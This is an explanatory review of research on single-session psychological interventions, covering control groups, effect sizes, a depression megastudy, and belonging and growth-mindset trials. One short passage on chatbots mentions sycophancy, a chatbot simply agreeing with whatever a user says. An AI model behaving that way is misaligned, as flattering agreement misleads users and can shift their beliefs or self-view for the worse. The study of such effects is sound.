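# Single-session intervention research and the effect of one chatbot conversation

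## What a single-session intervention is and how its effect is measured

A single-session intervention is a structured programme that aims to help a person within one encounter, whether or not that person comes back. It can be a session of several hours with a therapist, a lesson on a school computer or a short course on a phone. Psychologists have written such programmes for phobias, anxiety, depression, drinking, eating problems and children's behaviour problems. In *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, the psychologist Jessica Schleider and colleagues counted 415 separate trials.

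The definition excludes a first appointment spent on forms and diagnosis, even if the patient never returns, because nobody planned it to help by itself. It also excludes a heart-to-heart with a friend, which follows no programme. Length hardly matters to the definition. *Little Treatments, Promising Effects?* (Schleider and Weisz, 2017) pooled 50 trials with young people and accepted anything that involved one visit to a clinic, school or programme, including one-day courses with several modules. *Self-administered single-session interventions for mental health in young people* (Ball, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed programmes that young people work through alone, which took between one minute and an hour. A single session for a phobia can last three hours.

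### Why the field exists

"The most common number of sessions people access is one," Schleider said in Northwestern University's *When it comes to therapy sessions, sometimes just one can help*. A therapist who spends that session only on diagnosis may not get another chance to help.

Counts from very different services support this. CWU Mental Health Services, a university counselling service, reports that 150,255 students who used American college counselling centres in 2016–17 averaged 5.61 appointments, but the most common number was one. *Counselling in humanitarian settings* reports that 44% of 14,207 clients had a single session, though the share ranged from under 1% in one project to 86% in another.

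One session can be the most common number of psychotherapy sessions even when most patients attend more. In *Time on task limits psychotherapy's role in reducing the societal burden*, Strayhorn, Faraone and Zhang-James (2025) examined US health records of patients with intermittent explosive disorder, a diagnosis for repeated outbursts of impulsive aggression. Of the 8,108 patients who had any psychotherapy, about 18% had exactly one session, more than had any other number. The median was five sessions, and the mean was 16 because a few patients attended hundreds.

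Schleider and Weisz put the average treatment manual for young people at about 16 or 17 sessions, but young patients in outpatient clinics attend an average of 3.9. These counts don't show why people stop. Presumably some got what they came for and others gave up.

### Talmon's patients and Öst's

In the 1980s, Moshe Talmon, a psychologist at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, set out to learn how patients fared when they came to only one appointment. Hoyt and Talmon (2014), in *Capturing the Moment*, recall that about a third of the clinic's patients did not return after their first appointment, and that the staff considered them all failures. Talmon, Michael Hoyt and Robert Rosenbaum telephoned 200 patients who had come only once and found that many were satisfied and doing better.

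The three therapists then planned for it, telling 58 new patients, aged 8 to 80, that one visit might be enough and that more were available. Thirty-four chose to stop after one. When the therapists telephoned between three months and two years later, 88% of the single-session patients reported improvement in the problem that had brought them in.

Those figures launched single-session therapy as a method, but they are weak evidence of the session's effect. Patients decided whether to stop, and the ones who already felt better had the most reason to. The people who gave the therapy were also the ones who asked whether it had worked. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of similar patients who got no session.

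In Scientific American's *A Three-Hour Fix for Phobia, a Four-Day Therapy for OCD*, the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst recalls suspecting that some phobia patients did not need weeks of therapy, and offering to treat them in one session of up to three hours. The first to accept was a 35-year-old woman who feared spiders and lived five hours away. Finding 20 patients took him four years because people with phobias tend to arrange their lives around the fear instead of seeking help.

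The treatment is concentrated exposure. The therapist and patient list feared situations from least to most frightening, then work through them together. A person who fears spiders might begin by looking at one in a jar across the room and finish by holding it. According to *One-session treatment of specific phobias* (2008), the therapist also demonstrates the steps, challenges the patient's frightening predictions and rewards progress.

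After the first 20 patients, Öst ran trials with comparison groups. In an early one, 34 people with spider phobia received either one session with a therapist or a self-help manual to follow for two weeks. Those who saw the therapist did better, immediately afterwards and a year later.

In *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi-session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*, Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) tested a version for children in ordinary British clinics. The treatment actually takes two meetings, an hour of planning and then up to three hours of exposure, in which the child stays on each step until the fear has at least halved. The researchers randomly assigned 268 children to this treatment or to the usual weekly therapy. Six months later, they counted how many of ten set steps each child would take towards the feared thing. Children took an average of 7.4 steps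 after the single session and 7.1 after weekly therapy, compared with a median of three before treatment. Only 149 children took that final test, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because every child was offered treatment, the trial can show that the two treatments had similar results but not how much either achieved.

### Why improvement alone proves little

Suppose a university offers a 20-minute online programme to students with low mood, and a hundred students take it. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, where higher is worse, they average 18 beforehand and 14.4 three months later. Their mood has improved, but these scores alone don't show whether the programme caused the improvement.

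But many distressed people get better without an intervention. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, a paper on brain-injury research, cites a meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines the results of many others) of people with depression who were on waiting lists. Their symptoms fell by 10 to 15% within 2 to 20 weeks, and about a fifth of them recovered without treatment.

Timing also affects the scores, because people tend to enrol in a study or enter a clinic when they are at their worst. Some of the hundred students scored high because they had just failed an exam or slept poorly, and their next score would probably have been lower whatever they did. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

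Researchers without a control group sometimes compare their results with figures from other studies. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* compares a 57% recovery rate among veterans who completed treatment with published rates for untreated depression of 23% within three months and 32% within six. The gap is encouraging, but the therapy may not explain all of it, because veterans who complete a course of therapy also differ from untreated patients in other ways.

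*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) compared users' hopelessness and self-hate before and after five-to-eight-minute courses on the social network Tumblr. Measuring people minutes apart removes most of the natural recovery, but someone who has just finished a course about hopelessness can guess which answer its makers hope for.

### Control groups

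Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose the university instead recruits 300 students, and a computer randomly assigns each one to one of three groups. Motivation, exam results and bad nights then differ between the groups only by chance, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from what the groups did.

| Group (100 students each) | Before | Same day, afterwards | Three months later |
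|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute programme | 18.0 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 20 minutes of writing about hobbies | 18.0 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| Questionnaires only | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.2 |

The students who only fill in questionnaires are an assessment-only control, and their change shows the effect of time alone. The hobby writers are an active control. They do a task of similar length without the programme's content, so their change also includes the effects of attention, novelty and the wish to give a pleasing answer. After three months, the programme group has improved by 3.6 points. Time accounts for 1.8 of those points, and doing any structured task accounts for another 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points, a third of the total improvement, are the effect of the programme itself.

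*Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an estimate that natural variation in symptoms makes up 35% of the apparent treatment effect in depression and 34% in phobia. The estimate comes from trials that compared a treatment, a placebo and no treatment.

Many therapy trials use a waiting list instead, in which the control group gets the treatment later. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) describe considerable evidence in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* that waiting lists make treatments for depression look better than they are, for reasons that remain unclear. One possibility is that people who expect help soon do less to help themselves while they wait.

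The choice of control can therefore change the measured effect considerably. In Schleider and Weisz's 50 trials, single sessions had an average effect of 0.41 against no treatment or a waiting list, and 0.14 against active controls. Ball and colleagues found no significant difference between control types for depression, but only four of their 25 trials lacked an active control, so the comparison is weak.

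### Effect size, follow-up and persistence

Figures such as 0.41 are effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the students' scores have a standard deviation of 6, the programme's effect against hobby writing after three months is

(15.6 − 14.4) / 6 = 0.2.

The effect size is 0.3 when the comparison group only fills in questionnaires. A careless calculation that uses only the before-and-after change, 3.6 divided by 6, gives 0.6. Researchers call the measure d, g (which includes a correction for small samples) or SMD, for standardised mean difference. Dividing by the spread of scores lets them compare trials that used different questionnaires. Reviews often print a minus sign when symptoms have fallen, so a benefit may appear as −0.2.

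An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally called small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. Schleider and Weisz found an overall average of 0.32, which they interpret as a 58% chance that a young person who got the single session would do better than one in the control group. A 50% chance would mean no effect. The umbrella review found an effect of 0.25 across problems and age groups. It excluded reviews of debriefing after trauma, as well as sessions that used medication or aimed to make people readier to seek treatment, so the figure does not cover all types of single-session intervention.

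An average can also hide harm. The programme's average gain of 1.2 points could mean that every student gained that much, or that 90 students gained 2 points each and the other ten lost 6 each.

Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 0.2 runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the university could not rule out that its programme had no effect. It would need nearly 400 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

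A follow-up is a measurement taken days, weeks or months after the session, and persistence is the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable then. On the day of the session, the programme beat hobby writing by 2.4 points, an effect of 0.4. Three months later the effect was 0.2, so persistence was 50%. The effect shrank even though both groups improved. The programme group's average went from 15.0 to 14.4, but the hobby writers improved more and closed half the gap.

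To measure whether an effect lasts, researchers have to test the same people twice, and many trials do not. Natalia Kika, who reviewed the umbrella review for the mental-health research blog The Mental Elf, found that follow-ups ranged from immediately after the session to two years later, which was too varied to show how long the benefits last. Schleider and Weisz report average effects of 0.46 up to two weeks after the start of a trial, 0.31 between two and 13 weeks, and 0.07 from 13 weeks on. These averages come from different trials, so the decline may not mean that the benefits fade. More than a third of the 50 trials dealt with substance use, where effects were small throughout. If those trials also followed people for longest, the late average would be low even if nobody's benefit had faded.

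Dropout also makes follow-up results harder to interpret. If the students who ignore the three-month email are the ones the programme didn't help, the remaining scores will make the programme look more effective than it was.

### Beliefs, self-view and behaviour

A session can change people's beliefs about the world, their view of themselves, or their behaviour, and a change in one need not change the others. Beliefs about the world include whether a vaccine is safe or whether most new students feel lonely. Self-view is how people judge themselves and their prospects, from self-hatred to confidence. Depression questionnaires mostly measure self-view, though they also cover sleep and appetite. Behaviour is what people do after the session.

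The kinds of outcome are not always easy to separate. Many single-session programmes for teenagers teach that personality can change, which is a belief about people in general, in the hope that the teenager will feel less stuck. *Harnessing the Single-Session Intervention approach to promote scalable implementation of evidence-based practices* lists programmes that reduced self-hatred in young people who had injured themselves and strengthened their intention to stop. Only a later count of injuries would show whether they stopped. The same paper also lists effects on behaviour itself, such as less drinking among people with alcohol use disorder. For risky sexual behaviour, *Single-Session Interventions To Enhance HIV Outcomes among Adolescents and Young Adults* cites a meta-analysis of 67 trials with an average effect of 0.19.

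Much of this evidence is self-reported. Wright and colleagues counted a child's steps towards a dog, a measure that is harder to fake. When the outcome is yes or no, researchers usually compare percentages. If 30% of the programme group and 20% of the hobby writers join a student club, the effect is 10 percentage points.

### The question about chatbots

Ball and colleagues suggest chatbots as one way to bring single sessions to more people. Since 2024, experimenters have run trials of single conversations with AI chatbots, on personal distress but also on conspiracy theories and politics. A chatbot conversation of ten or twenty minutes is as long as many of the programmes above, but most such conversations are not single-session interventions, because the user has not signed up for a programme and the chatbot may simply agree with whatever the user says, a tendency known as sycophancy. How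 far one conversation can change a person's beliefs, self-view or behaviour, for better or worse, and how much of the change remains weeks later both matter for regulation. Some rules and safety tests rest on a repeated-exposure assumption, which is the stated or implicit premise that a chatbot can seriously harm a user only through repeated or prolonged use.

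## Ten-minute online programmes for depression

*A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (Kaveladze and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials of single sessions so far. The researchers randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with symptoms of depression to one of twelve short programmes or to a control lesson about trout. A megastudy tests many interventions at once against the same control group and with the same questionnaires, so its results are easier to compare than those of twelve separate trials with different participants and controls.

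### Twelve programmes and a lesson about trout

In spring 2024, the researchers invited anyone aged 13 or over to submit a free online programme that took less than ten minutes and needed no therapist. Fifty teams, whose members included students, popular YouTubers and people from mental-health app companies, sent in 66 programmes. Researchers, people who had experienced depression and 335 pilot testers helped choose nine of them.

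The organisers then added two more outside that process. One teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that helps people manage strong emotions. The other came from Calm Health, and the organisers included it to thank the company for a donation that paid for the data collection. The twelfth programme already existed and served as a benchmark. It teaches behavioural activation, which means planning enjoyable or worthwhile activities to improve mood, and a version of it had helped adolescents in an earlier trial.

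The programmes have little in common except their length. In one, a psychologist describes five one-minute habits. In another, participants watch a Thai life insurance advertisement about a man who does good deeds, and are then asked to plan a good deed of their own. In a third, a language model writes a story about someone who has the same negative thought as the participant and overcomes it.

Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal, which had the best results overall, consists of text and exercises. Participants first learn why it can help to reframe a negative thought by looking for another believable interpretation of the same situation. Then they choose a thought of their own and reframe it. Someone who thinks "She hasn't replied, so she must be sick of me" might write that the friend has had a busy week. The ten-minute programme came out of nearly ten years of design work, and an earlier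 trial had tested a longer version.

The control group watched a three-minute video, answered multiple-choice questions, read a passage and did a writing exercise, all about trout. The researchers wanted a task that demanded similar attention without affecting anyone's mood.

Participants came from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, websites where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone had to score at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered a person in the past two weeks. The average score was 15.4, which counts as moderately severe. About 500 people took each programme and 1,500 learned about trout. Four weeks later, 78% of all participants answered the final survey, and the share did not differ significantly between the groups.

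### Immediately after the session

On the day of the programme, the researchers measured four attitudes that might affect recovery: agency (the belief that one can find ways around problems), hopelessness, the expectation that one's depression can change, and readiness to make changes. They did not measure depression that day because a questionnaire about the past two weeks can't detect a change that happened ten minutes ago.

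Eleven of the twelve programmes raised agency more than the trout lesson did, with effects between 0.12 and 0.37. Expectations and readiness each improved more with eleven of the programmes than with the lesson. Nine programmes reduced hopelessness more than the lesson did, but the effects were smaller, from 0.11 to 0.18. Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal had the largest effect on any outcome, raising agency by 0.37.

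Some of this may be due to participants' politeness. The study's advertisement invited people to help test a mental-health resource, and those who took the trout lesson could not tell from it which answers its makers hoped for.

By the fourth week, the average effect of the twelve programmes on agency had fallen from about 0.21 to 0.08, just under 40% of its initial size. The effect of Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal on agency had fallen from 0.37 to 0.16. Hopelessness and expectations no longer differed detectably between any programme and the control.

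### Depression after four weeks

Among the people who learned about trout, the average depression score fell by three points, an effect size of 0.58 relative to their starting scores. In a study without a control group, the trout lesson would have looked like a reasonably effective treatment.

Natural recovery and regression to the mean probably explain part of the improvement, especially since the researchers admitted only people who scored 10 or more when they signed up. About 60% of all participants had also received some formal support in the previous month, from sources including therapists, doctors, apps and self-help books.

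People who took Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal improved by 0.76 points more than the trout group, an effect size of 0.15. Mindful Attention Skills, a series of videos about noticing and replacing unhelpful judgements, came second with an advantage of 0.72 points (effect size 0.14). The average advantage across all twelve programmes was 0.35 points (effect size 0.07).

Even the best programme's advantage was worth less than one step on one question of the PHQ-9, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. People who took that programme improved by about 3.75 points in total, and people who learned about trout instead improved by four-fifths as much.

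Even the two best results could be due to chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. But someone who tests twelve useless programmes has a 46% chance of finding at least one significant difference, in either direction, if the tests are independent. When Kaveladze and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each effect, all the immediate effects remained significant, but neither effect on depression did.

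That doesn't prove that the two programmes failed. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal is 0.03 to 0.26, so the programme may well do some good. Its true effect is probably below 0.15, though, because the best result among twelve programmes tends to be partly due to luck. The ranking is not very stable either. In a further analysis that allowed for people in different groups interpreting the questions differently, only a third programme, Mindful Acceptance, beat the trout lesson on depression.

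The average of 0.07 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.13) is a better guide to what such programmes do, because it doesn't depend on selecting the best-performing one.

UT Austin's press release, *10-Minute Digital Program Reduces Symptoms of Depression in Landmark Trial*, was less cautious. It describes Mindful Attention Skills, which one of the university's psychologists helped to develop, as one of only two programmes with lasting effects, and does not mention the correction.

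Kaveladze and colleagues argue that an effect this small could still matter because the programmes cost almost nothing to distribute. The Thai advertisement has had more than 120 million views on YouTube since 2014. Their argument is reasonable if the average effect is real and people who come across a programme online respond as the paid participants did. Many of those participants were probably not looking for help, so the effect could be larger for people who are. It could also be smaller, because unpaid users are more likely to click away.

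### Less readiness to change

Straight after the session, people who had taken a programme were more ready than the trout group to make changes to overcome their depression. Four weeks later they were slightly less ready, by an average of 0.05.

One explanation the researchers suggest is that people may have felt let down when their early confidence faded and the hoped-for change did not come. That would make the result a mild iatrogenic effect, meaning harm caused by an intervention meant to help. The researchers know of only one other published case among self-guided digital programmes of this kind.

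Alternatively, the trout group may have been unusually ready to make changes. They had signed up to test a mental-health resource but had received only information about fish, so they may still have been expecting the resource when they answered the survey question about making changes.

The other measurements give little support to the idea that people felt let down. If they had, they should also have become more hopeless or less convinced that their depression could change, but the groups did not differ on either. People who had taken a programme still reported slightly more agency. The readiness scale is also weak. The researchers wrote it for this study, and it has only two questions, about how important change is to the person right now and how confident they are of making it. Answers to the two were only loosely related. Someone whose depression has eased might also reasonably consider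 change less important, which would lower their readiness score.

Still, anyone who accepts the average benefit should take this possible harm seriously, because the evidence for each is about equally strong. The effect is 0.05 for the harm and 0.07 for the benefit, and both only just reach significance.

The decline was clearest for the Personalized Intervention Recommender, which asks people which symptom they most want to improve and then suggests an app, a therapist or another form of support. Its effect on readiness was −0.14, and the authors don't list this among the results that lost significance after correction. The researchers did not systematically record harms, so the trial can't show whether anyone became seriously worse after a programme.

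### The earlier record

The effect of 0.07 is much smaller than the average of 0.32 that Schleider and Weisz found in their 50 trials with young people, but that average covers many problems. Single sessions had an effect of 0.56 in trials aimed at anxiety and 0.54 in trials aimed at conduct problems such as aggression. The effect on symptoms of depression was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.48, so even in 2017 the evidence did not show that single sessions reduced depression. Only six of the 50 trials had set out to treat it.

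Better evidence came in 2022 from a trial that recruited 2,452 American adolescents aged 13 to 16 through Instagram during the COVID-19 pandemic. A computer assigned each participant to one of three online programmes that took 20 to 30 minutes. The first was the original, teenage version of the megastudy's behavioural activation programme, in which participants chose three activities that mattered to them, planned when to do them and prepared for obstacles. The second taught that personality can change. It explained how the brain adapts, presented stories from older teenagers and asked participants to write advice for a younger student. The third, a control programme, encouraged teenagers to share their feelings with people close to them but taught no particular skill.

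Three months later, both active programmes had reduced depression by 0.18 more than the control. The benefits faded less than in the megastudy. The immediate effects on hopelessness were 0.26 and 0.28, and between half and two-thirds of each remained after three months. But about 40% of the teenagers did not complete the follow-up, so the researchers estimated many of the final scores statistically. The results were similar when they analysed only the teenagers who completed the follow-up.

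That trial is one of 17 in the depression analysis by Ball and colleagues, who found an average effect of 0.11. An earlier version of their paper, which the megastudy cites, gave 0.12. Effects varied widely between trials, and a new trial's effect would probably fall between a benefit of 0.42 and a difference of 0.19 in favour of the control group. The average is also a poor guide to how long the effect lasts, because the reviewers used the earliest measurement after each programme, which was often on the same day.

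Before the megastudy, these programmes had mostly failed with adults. Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard (2023), in *Efficacy of an Unguided, Digital Single-Session Intervention for Internalizing Symptoms*, tested COMET, the Common Elements Toolbox, on 828 paid online participants who reported a past or current mental-health condition. The programme takes 30 to 40 minutes and teaches participants to question a negative thought, plan pleasant activities, list three good things and write something kind to themselves. Half the participants took COMET and the rest went on a waiting list.

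The two groups hardly differed in depression, anxiety or well-being after two, four or eight weeks. In the COMET group, 93% finished the programme and nearly all of them wrote sensible answers to the exercises, so carelessness does not explain the result. COMET did better in an earlier trial with undergraduates, reducing depression by 0.20 after four weeks and 0.17 after twelve, compared with a lesson on study skills.

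The results of the adult COMET trial and the megastudy agree quite well, though they may look contradictory. Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard recruited enough people for the COMET trial to detect an effect of 0.20. Among participants who completed their assigned task, COMET's effect on depression after two weeks was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.20. The megastudy's average effect of 0.07 is well within that interval, and a trial of COMET's size would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

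| Evidence | Participants | Control | Time of measurement | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleider and Weisz | Young people, 16 trials | Various | Various | 0.21, not significant |
| 2022 trial | 2,452 adolescents | Supportive programme | Three months | 0.18 for both programmes |
| Ball and colleagues | Young people, 17 trials | Mostly active | Earliest available | 0.11 |
| Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard | 796 adults who completed their task | Waiting list | Two and eight weeks | 0.06 and 0.03, not significant |
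| Kaveladze and colleagues | 7,505 adults | Trout lesson | Four weeks | 0.07 on average, 0.15 for the best programme |

In the table, a positive number means that depression fell further in the programme group.

### The claim that 83% of patients improved

Some readers have misunderstood the most quotable figure about single sessions, which comes from the 2025 umbrella review. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Single-session interventions can improve mental health for 83% of patients*, for example, reports that 83% of the patients who took part benefited.

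The umbrella review *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* gathered 24 earlier reviews, and 20 of them, or 83%, reported a significant benefit for at least one outcome. The 83% is a share of reviews, not of patients who improved. A review that examined anxiety, depression and drinking and found a small average benefit for anxiety alone would count towards it. Northwestern University's press release explains the figure correctly in its text, but its subheading mentions hundreds of clinical trials and then says that "83% reported positive effects". A reader could easily take that for a share of trials, and Becker's reported it as a share of patients.

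The review's pooled effect of 0.25 implies about a 57% chance that a person who had a single session did better than someone in a control group. The same conversion gives about 54% for the best programme in the megastudy and 52% for the average one.

Even the 0.25 needs some caution. It comes from only 12 of the 24 reviews, since the others did not combine their trials into a comparable average. It covers problems ranging from phobias to smoking, and much of the evidence concerns sessions with a therapist. The Mental Elf points out that some of the reviews included trials without random assignment, where people who chose the session may have been more motivated from the start.

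### Why the estimates shrank

Small trials can exaggerate effects when only the successful ones become known. With 50 people in each group, a difference is usually statistically significant only if it is about 0.4 or more. If the programme's true effect is 0.1, only the trials that happen to find 0.4 or more will look like successes. Researchers are more likely to write up these trials and journals are more likely to accept them, which is known as publication bias. One of the early trials of the lesson on changing personality, with 96 young people, found an effect on depression of 0.32 by their own reports and 0.60 by their parents' reports. The 2022 trial was about 25 times as large and found an effect of 0.18.

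Schleider and Weisz found mixed evidence of publication bias. The 47 published trials had an average effect of 0.34, while three unpublished dissertations averaged −0.08, but three is too few to establish much. More precise trials tended to find smaller effects, as expected under publication bias, but many of these were trials on substance use, where effects were small. Ball and colleagues found no statistical evidence of bias in the depression trials they reviewed, although they had searched only for published work.

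The megastudy avoids most of this problem because the researchers registered their analysis before collecting data and published all twelve results together. If twelve teams had each run one of the comparisons, the two that found a significant effect could each have published a success, and the other ten might have published nothing.

Stricter control groups also lower the estimates. The 0.14 that Schleider and Weisz found against active controls is about the same as the megastudy's best result. But control groups can't fully explain the low estimates, because COMET failed even against a waiting list.

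Age may also matter. In the 2017 meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.42 for children up to 11 and 0.19 for teenagers over about 15. Schleider and Weisz suggest that younger children's unhelpful beliefs have had less time to become fixed. The behavioural activation programme seems to fit this pattern, since it reduced depression by 0.18 in teenagers after three months but by a non-significant 0.08 in the megastudy's adults after four weeks. But the adult version was also much shorter, so age may not be the reason.

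Adolescents do not always benefit either. *Effects of a Digital Parent–Child Single-Session Growth Mindset Intervention on Adolescent Depression* describes a trial with 390 parent–child pairs in Hong Kong. The children's depression scores changed differently in the three groups, but the groups had also differed at the start, so the researchers could not attribute the difference in change to the programme.

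The adults in these trials were also unusual in that they did paid tasks online. In *Are online workers amenable to digital interventions?*, Lorenzo-Luaces and Peipert (2025) note that three large trials of single online sessions found no meaningful effect on such workers. None of those trials had selected people who wanted to learn the skills. The weak results in adults may therefore partly reflect participants' low interest in getting help, and a trial that recruits only paid workers cannot separate that from the effect of age.

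## Single sessions that changed grades and drinking

The main trials of online programmes for depression relied on participants' own reports of how they felt and followed them for three months at most. Schools and colleges record grades anyway, so researchers can check much later whether a short exercise made a difference. Researchers have also followed thousands of heavy drinkers for a year after a short talk with a doctor or nurse, though these studies relied mostly on the drinkers' own reports.

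### The social-belonging exercise

New students often wonder whether they fit in. Someone from a group with few members on campus may take a bad mark or a lonely weekend as evidence that people like them don't belong there. The social-belonging exercise offers another explanation, that most students feel out of place at first and the feeling passes. Most randomised field experiments on belonging have used this exercise, according to *Who feels like they belong?*, a paper on personality and college life.

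The psychologists Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen published the best-known early trial in 2011. In a session of about an hour, first-year students at a selective American college read what the researchers presented as survey results and quotations from older students. According to these results, older students of all races had worried about belonging in their first year and had later come to feel at home. Each participant then wrote an essay about how their own experience fitted this pattern, and read it to a video camera so that future students could watch it. This let participants feel that they were giving help instead of receiving it, and people tend to find a message more convincing once they have argued for it themselves. The control groups went through similar steps on a topic unrelated to belonging.

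The trial had 92 participants, 49 of them Black and 43 White. Over the next three years, Black students who had done the exercise got better grades than those in the control groups, and the gap between Black and White students' grades halved. *Addressing Stereotype Threat is Critical to Diversity and Inclusion in Organizational Psychology* describes the gain as lasting throughout college. But with only 49 Black students split between several groups, the estimate is imprecise and may be exaggerated.

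Twelve years later, *Where and With Whom Does a Brief Social-Belonging Intervention Promote Progress* (2023) reported a much larger trial by Walton and 36 collaborators, with 26,911 students at 22 American colleges and universities. Students did the exercise online before they arrived, in under 30 minutes. It raised the share who completed their first year as full-time students, especially in groups whose members had historically been less likely to do so.

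The gain was small, however. The researchers estimated that if 749 similar institutions used the exercise, about 12,000 more students a year would complete their first year full-time, out of roughly a million who start, an increase of about one percentage point.

The exercise also worked only where a student's group had real opportunities to belong. Walton told Stanford News (2023) that where colleges don't offer these opportunities, "just working with students psychologically won't move the needle".

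### The National Study of Learning Mindsets

A second group of exercises is meant to change what students believe about their intelligence. Students with a fixed mindset think people are either clever or not, so they see having to work hard as a bad sign. The exercises teach a growth mindset, which is the belief that ability can develop through effort, better methods and help from others. The personality programme in the depression trials applies the same idea to character.

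The largest careful test took place in American high schools in the 2015–16 school year. *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019) describes two online sessions of about 25 minutes each, roughly 20 days apart, so this was not strictly a single-session intervention. In the first, 14- and 15-year-olds learned that the brain is like a muscle that grows stronger with demanding work. In the second, they thought about how this applied to their own lives. They read stories from older students and admired adults, and wrote advice for a struggling future student. The control group had similar lessons about how the brain works, without the claim that intelligence can grow.

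A research company drew schools at random from about 12,000 public high schools, and the 65 that took part and supplied grades closely resembled public high schools nationwide. A computer assigned 12,490 students individually to one of the two programmes. Neither the students nor their teachers knew the purpose of the study, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance.

They had predicted that the programme would help lower-achieving students, whom they defined as the half with the lower grades in each school. At the end of the year, those students' average grade in their main subjects was 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale than in the control group, an effect size of 0.11. The share of lower achievers with an average below 2.0 (mostly D and F grades) fell from 46% to 41%.

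Students of all abilities also seemed more willing to take hard courses. The following year, 36% of those who had taken the programme enrolled in advanced mathematics, compared with 33% of the control group. This result is less certain because the researchers had not registered the analysis and only 41 schools supplied the data.

Education researchers expect smaller effects than psychotherapy researchers, who would find an effect of 0.11 disappointing. Yeager and colleagues point to a set of secondary-school programmes that the US government had funded because they seemed promising. These typically cost thousands of dollars per student, and their median effect was 0.03.

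### How a short exercise could have a lasting effect

By June, most students have probably stopped thinking about something they read on a school computer in September. The psychologists who design these exercises propose that the session can still have an effect because it changes how students interpret an early setback, and the consequences of that interpretation then reinforce it.

Suppose a girl fails her first maths test at a new school. If she concludes that she is no good at maths, she may stop asking questions and do as little as possible, and the next bad mark will confirm what she thought. If she concludes instead that she needs to study differently, she may ask the teacher for help, and a better mark will then support that view and make it easier to ask again. A single session could therefore affect her later marks by changing only her first conclusion.

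This could explain why grades might improve for a year or more while effects on agency and hopelessness shrink within weeks. It could also work in reverse. Someone who left a conversation convinced that their friends despised them might avoid those friends, hear from them less and take that as proof. These trials did not test this.

Some of the evidence fits the theory well. Walton and Cohen asked participants to fill in short daily questionnaires for a week after the session. Black students in the control group felt they belonged less on days when things had gone badly, but Black students who had done the exercise did not.

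The programme changed students' beliefs by about the same amount in every school in the national study, with an average effect of 0.33 among lower achievers, but its effect on their grades differed between schools. Yeager and colleagues suspected that classmates explained the difference. At the end of the second session, they had let students choose problems for a maths worksheet, some easy and some hard but instructive. They used the control group's choices to measure how willing students at each school were to take on a challenge.

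Lower achievers gained more where their classmates chose harder problems. Outside the highest-achieving quarter of schools, they gained 0.18 grade points where students were most willing to take on hard problems. Perhaps teenagers who start volunteering for difficult work lose standing with their classmates if nobody else volunteers.

But nobody assigned students to adventurous or timid classmates, and schools where pupils choose hard problems may also have better teachers. The statistical evidence for the pattern is not very strong, since chance alone would produce one like it about 3% of the time. A year's grades combine many tests and assignments, so a burst of effort that wore off by winter might still raise the average a little, without any self-reinforcing process.

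### The dispute over mindset research

The national study is one of many mindset trials, and most of the others were less careful. In *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students’ Academic Achievement?*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) combined results from 79 samples and concluded that the apparent benefits were probably due to poor study design, bad reporting and bias. They also found that researchers with a financial interest in positive results reported larger effects than those without one.

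Another team, led by the psychologist Jeni Burnette, published a meta-analysis at almost the same time and reached a more favourable conclusion. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* compares the two meta-analyses. Burnette's team looked separately at the students whom each trial's researchers had expected to benefit most, such as those with low grades.

| Meta-analysis | Trials or students included | Effect on academic achievement |
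|---|---|---|
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | All trials | 0.05, not significant after correction for publication bias |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | Trials that demonstrably changed students' mindsets | 0.04, not significant |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | The six trials of the highest quality | 0.02, not significant |
| Burnette and colleagues | Students expected to benefit most, where schools delivered the programme as planned | 0.14 |
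| Burnette and colleagues | Other students | 0.04 |

If a growth mindset improves grades, the trials that succeeded in changing mindsets should have had larger effects than those that did not. The second row shows no such difference, which counts against the theory.

Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, replied that a meta-analysis should examine how much the effects vary and who benefits, not only whether an intervention works on average. They also argued that Macnamara and Burgoyne's data show a benefit for the students the programmes were meant to help. The Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter?* adds that Macnamara's 2018 meta-analysis had also found a difference between low and high achievers. Macnamara answered that she had not systematically assessed the quality of those older studies,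 and that more than twice as many studies were now available.

In their reply, *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2024) noted that they had tested 11 preregistered possible explanations for differences between trials, whereas Burnette's team had tested two. The reply's title presents Tipton's commentary as an example of the bias they had described. Four of the commentary's six authors had worked on the national study, which gives them a stake in the outcome but doesn't make their statistical argument wrong.

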